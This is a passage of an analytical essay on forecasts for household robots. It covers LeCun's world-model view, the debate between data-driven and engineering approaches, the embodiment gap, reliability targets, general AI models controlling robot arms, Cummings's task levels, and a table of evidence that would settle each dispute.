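Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks robots are limited by what they can predict. At Davos in January 2026 he said that none of the companies building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to Newsroom America. He has argued for years that an agent in a new situation has to predict the results of its actions. Language models learn by predicting text, in which people have already picked out what matters. Video is full of detail that doesn't matter, so a system that tries to predict all of it wastes most of its effort. LeCun concludes that robots need a different kind of model that ignores this detail and makes more abstract predictions.

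Levine accepts that a system learning to predict what a camera sees through a window, such as clouds, water, cars and people, could spend forever on the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. But he thinks a robot can use its task to decide where to look. Similarly, someone who watches sport for a year and only then learns that they will have to play tennis has wasted much of the year, because they would have watched the tennis closely if they had known from the start.

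LeCun's position does not clearly imply a late date. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model of the kind he favors, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could control robots to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. These are simple tasks, but if he is right about the method, progress could be quick once companies adopt it. He has since left Meta to start a company that builds such models, so he too has a commercial interest.

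The dispute is partly about what counts as good enough prediction. World-action models already predict how a scene will change, and a language model that warns about a pan handle sticking out over a stove has made a kind of prediction. LeCun would say that neither is good enough, but without a test for that standard, every robot failure can look like evidence for his view.

### Data or engineering

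Hurst calls the premise behind collecting more data "fundamentally flawed", according to Newsroom America, which does not give his reasons. He does not reject machine learning, since he told Quanta Magazine that good movement comes from choosing the right motors and letting a neural network practise a million times in simulation. He also said that Agility's robot could not reliably handle every staircase or doorway. He probably thinks that data cannot make up for a poorly designed body or a poor grasp of physics.

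In May 2025, roboticists at their largest research conference debated the motion that "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for the motion. Rus said that physics-based models fail outside controlled settings because real tasks are too unpredictable. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its training data grew, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program.

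Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them, systems may work "until they suddenly don't". Billard argued that robot data are scarce and physical tasks endlessly varied, so a system that relies on the quantity of data alone will be brittle. Animesh Garg wanted to combine mathematical models with large amounts of data.

The sides were closer than the motion suggests. Rus's laboratory records fingertip pressure, gaze and muscle movements while volunteers cook, so her data include much of what Brooks says is missing from video. Goldberg's package sorters already mix learned and hand-built parts. Tedrake spoke for data, but he also thinks robots will need models, and he said that solving robotics "may take decades", so confidence in data doesn't imply an early date. Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to "solve robotics",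 a question raised in the blog post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*.

### What engineers must redo for each robot

A general model still has to run on a particular body. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, use the term *embodiment gap* for the distance between what robots can share, such as a trained model, and what a given robot can carry out. They divide the remaining work into four stages:

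- Engineers connect the model's plans to skills the robot has.
- They match the model's commands to the robot's controls, since the same command can move two arms differently.
- They get the robot to make steady contact with objects and correct its grip.
- They make sure it can stop safely, try again and recover after a failure.

Three researchers sorted 21 methods by the stage where most of the work remained. They put none in the last stage, which covers safe stopping and recovery, the abilities that a robot near a child and a hot pan would need most. Domae and colleagues take this to mean that these abilities have not become a central aim of research on these models. A less worrying explanation is that no method has progressed far enough for safety to be its main remaining problem. The sorting was also uncertain, since all three agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21 methods.

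The embodiment gap is a good argument against expecting one model to make every robot capable at once, but a weaker one against a single early home robot, because a company that sells thousands of identical machines has to adapt its model to their body only once. New hardware can mean repeating some of that work. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the company planned to change it in the next version. The company's later success at folding shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms suggests that adapting to such changes is getting easier, at least for some tasks.

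Some arguments for late dates apply only to humanoids. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that humanoids are rarely the best solution today, because having to balance on legs complicates even simple tasks. A wheeled robot avoids that problem, and Brooks's warnings about falling robots hardly apply to it.

### From 95% to 99.99%

People who expect late dates argue that demonstrations show success rates closer to 95%, that homes need something near 99.99%, and that the improvement will take many years. It requires cutting failures 500-fold, from one in 20 attempts to one in 10,000. A household robot that does 50 small jobs a day would go from two or three mistakes daily to one every 200 days.

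Falkoff (2025), an investor in robot companies, argues in *When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?* that time spent fixing errors eliminates the output that makes a robot worth buying, and that research on general robot models has emphasized novelty over reliability. He advises founders to expect to spend most of their engineering hours making robots robust.

Goldberg's package sorters give a rough idea of how hard it is to make robots more reliable. Ambi's 22 years of data cover just over 100 million packages, or about seven seconds each, which suggests a pace of around 500 an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a package "a few times an hour". Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%, after years of practice at one narrow job. At 99.99%, a machine would drop one package every 19 hours or so. But a dropped package does little harm and staff can pick it up, so Ambi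 may have had no reason to reduce drops further.

Levine replies that robots can correct their mistakes. If a robot succeeds in 95% of attempts, notices every failure and may try each job three times, it will fail at one job in 8,000, provided the failures are independent. Its success rate per job is then almost 99.99%, without any improvement in skill.

Retrying makes a robot reliable only if it can detect its own failures. If it detects nine in ten, its final success rate cannot rise above about 99.5%, however many times it tries again. Failures also tend to repeat, since a robot that fails to detect a glass bowl the first time will probably miss it the second time too. Some failures, such as burning someone, cannot be undone by trying again. For chores where mistakes are visible and do little harm, such as picking up toys, the need for reliability may delay robots by only a few years.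 For work with heat, blades, medicines or small children, it is the best reason to expect a late date.

Noticing a failure is part of general context-awareness. For example, a robot that throws away a meal cannot know this was a mistake unless it understands that someone wanted the meal.

### What general models supply

The most ambitious argument for early dates says that robots already have most of what they need:

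1. Today's robot bodies are good enough, because a person who teleoperates one can do a great deal with it.
2. General AI models can work out much of what that person would know about a scene.
3. Only the link from understanding to movement is missing, and engineers know how to train it.
4. Capable robots are therefore a few years away.

Tedrake supports the first premise. "If you put a human brain through the hardware we have today," he told Quanta Magazine, "it's incredibly capable." Expert operators also succeeded every time when they controlled RoboDojo's real arms. But Tau's robots still clean clumsily, even though people help control them.

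Levine cites progress in common sense as a reason to expect an early date. Five years earlier, he said, researchers had no idea how to give a machine common sense, but a general model can now predict from an image of a slippery-floor sign what might happen to someone who walks past it. He does not claim that this prediction matches an expert's, and noticing the sign without being prompted is harder.

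The word "only" in the third premise obscures most of the difficulty. Physical Intelligence explains that the web contains few instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because people know how to do it but can't put it into words. When the company skipped its own robot pretraining and trained an ordinary vision-language model directly on Holson's tasks, the model completed none of them.

Since December 2025, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have controlled simulated robot arms better than many policies trained for the purpose, which is now the strongest evidence for an early date. General models evidently do more to turn understanding into movement than most roboticists expected. They are still weak at precise work, and Astra damaged real hardware.

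Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, predicts nearly the opposite order of progress. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a 2017 paper for Chatham House, she sorts tasks into four levels. Skills are automatic, like keeping an aircraft level. Rules are procedures, like a checklist for an engine failure. Knowledge applies when no procedure fits, and expertise is judgment that comes from long experience. Machines do best at skills, provided their sensors are reliable, and become less suitable as uncertainty grows with each level.

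In the kitchen, gripping the pan would be a skill, and "keep handles away from the edge" would be a rule. Deciding what to do about the half-eaten lunch would need knowledge, and perhaps expertise if the family was in the middle of an argument. Waymo's failures fit the framework well, since its cars steer very well but make mistakes when people have changed the rules of a place. General models do not fit it. On RoboDojo, they were relatively good at unfamiliar goals but poor at inserting tubes. AI has also proved famous theorems, while robots still drop packages.

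Cummings's lowest level seems to combine two different kinds of task. Keeping an aircraft level is easy to automate because instruments measure the error and a simple correction fixes it. Folding a shirt feels just as automatic to a person, but no instrument measures how far the shirt is from folded. Her upper levels need a similar division. A theorem is hard to prove, but everything needed to prove it is available from the start. A kitchen robot may have no way to see whether a diner is coming back, and it can't find out by reasoning more. Her warning still holds for that kind of uncertainty, though it gives only an order of difficulty, not dates.

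### AI that does robotics research

Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, describes a widespread belief in San Francisco that AI in data centers will soon take over all intellectual work. If it does, it will also take over the design of robots and their software, and dates forecast from the past pace of research will be too late. Newman cautions that nearly all visible AI progress has been in work done inside a computer.

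How much AI speeds up robotics research depends on how much of the work is programming and analysis. Suppose AI makes those tasks ten times faster. A ten-year project that spends half its time on them would then take five and a half years, while one that spends a fifth of its time on them would take more than eight. The rest of the time goes into building hardware, collecting data and running trials. AI can help plan this work better, but it still has to be done.

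Companies can shorten trials by using more robots. At one kitchen a day, one robot would need more than eight years to be tested in 3,000 unfamiliar kitchens, while 100 robots could cover them in a month, though the company would still have to find the kitchens. AI could plausibly speed up robotics research enough to bring dates forward by several years, but nobody seems to have measured this effect, so any specific figure would be a guess.

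### Observations that would count against each side

Some of these disputes would continue even after a robot went on sale, because the two sides want different things from it. For each dispute, the table gives the kind of disagreement and results that should change the minds of supporters on either side.

| Dispute | What it concerns | Would count against late dates | Would count against early dates |
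|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | Facts, and how to count data | A robot trained on less than 1,000 years of data does most chores in new homes | Success in new homes levels off while data grow a hundredfold |
| Robots' own data, simulation and video | Facts | Cheap data improve chores that no robot has practised | Each new chore still needs its own teleoperation data |
| Touch | Facts, and the speed required | A camera-only robot finds keys in a full bag | With equal training, robots that can feel pull far ahead |
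| World models | Facts and definitions | Policies that make no predictions do as well on new tasks as those that do | Policies still miss delayed dangers, however much data they get |
| Data or engineering | Mostly definitions | One learned model works safely with little hand-built software | Every dependable robot still relies on hand-built parts |
| Embodiment gap | Facts | A model runs safely on a new robot after a day's adjustment | Each new version of a robot needs months of work |
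| Reliability | Standard of success | Operators in customers' homes step in ten times less often each year | Success levels off near 99% |
| Judgment from general models | Facts | Robots tell a finished meal from an interrupted one, unprompted | Robots become skilful with objects but still misjudge people |
| AI research | Facts | New robots take far less time to develop | Robots improve no faster as AI takes over more of the research |

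Holson has published harder tasks that could supply some of these results. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his follow-up list, a robot has to sort five playing cards while holding them so that an opponent can't see them. Success with cameras alone would seriously weaken Brooks's argument. Another task is to carry a coffee table through a doorway with a person, adjusting if the person stops, turns or loses their grip. Few other proposed tests require a robot to handle an object and pay attention to a person at the same time.
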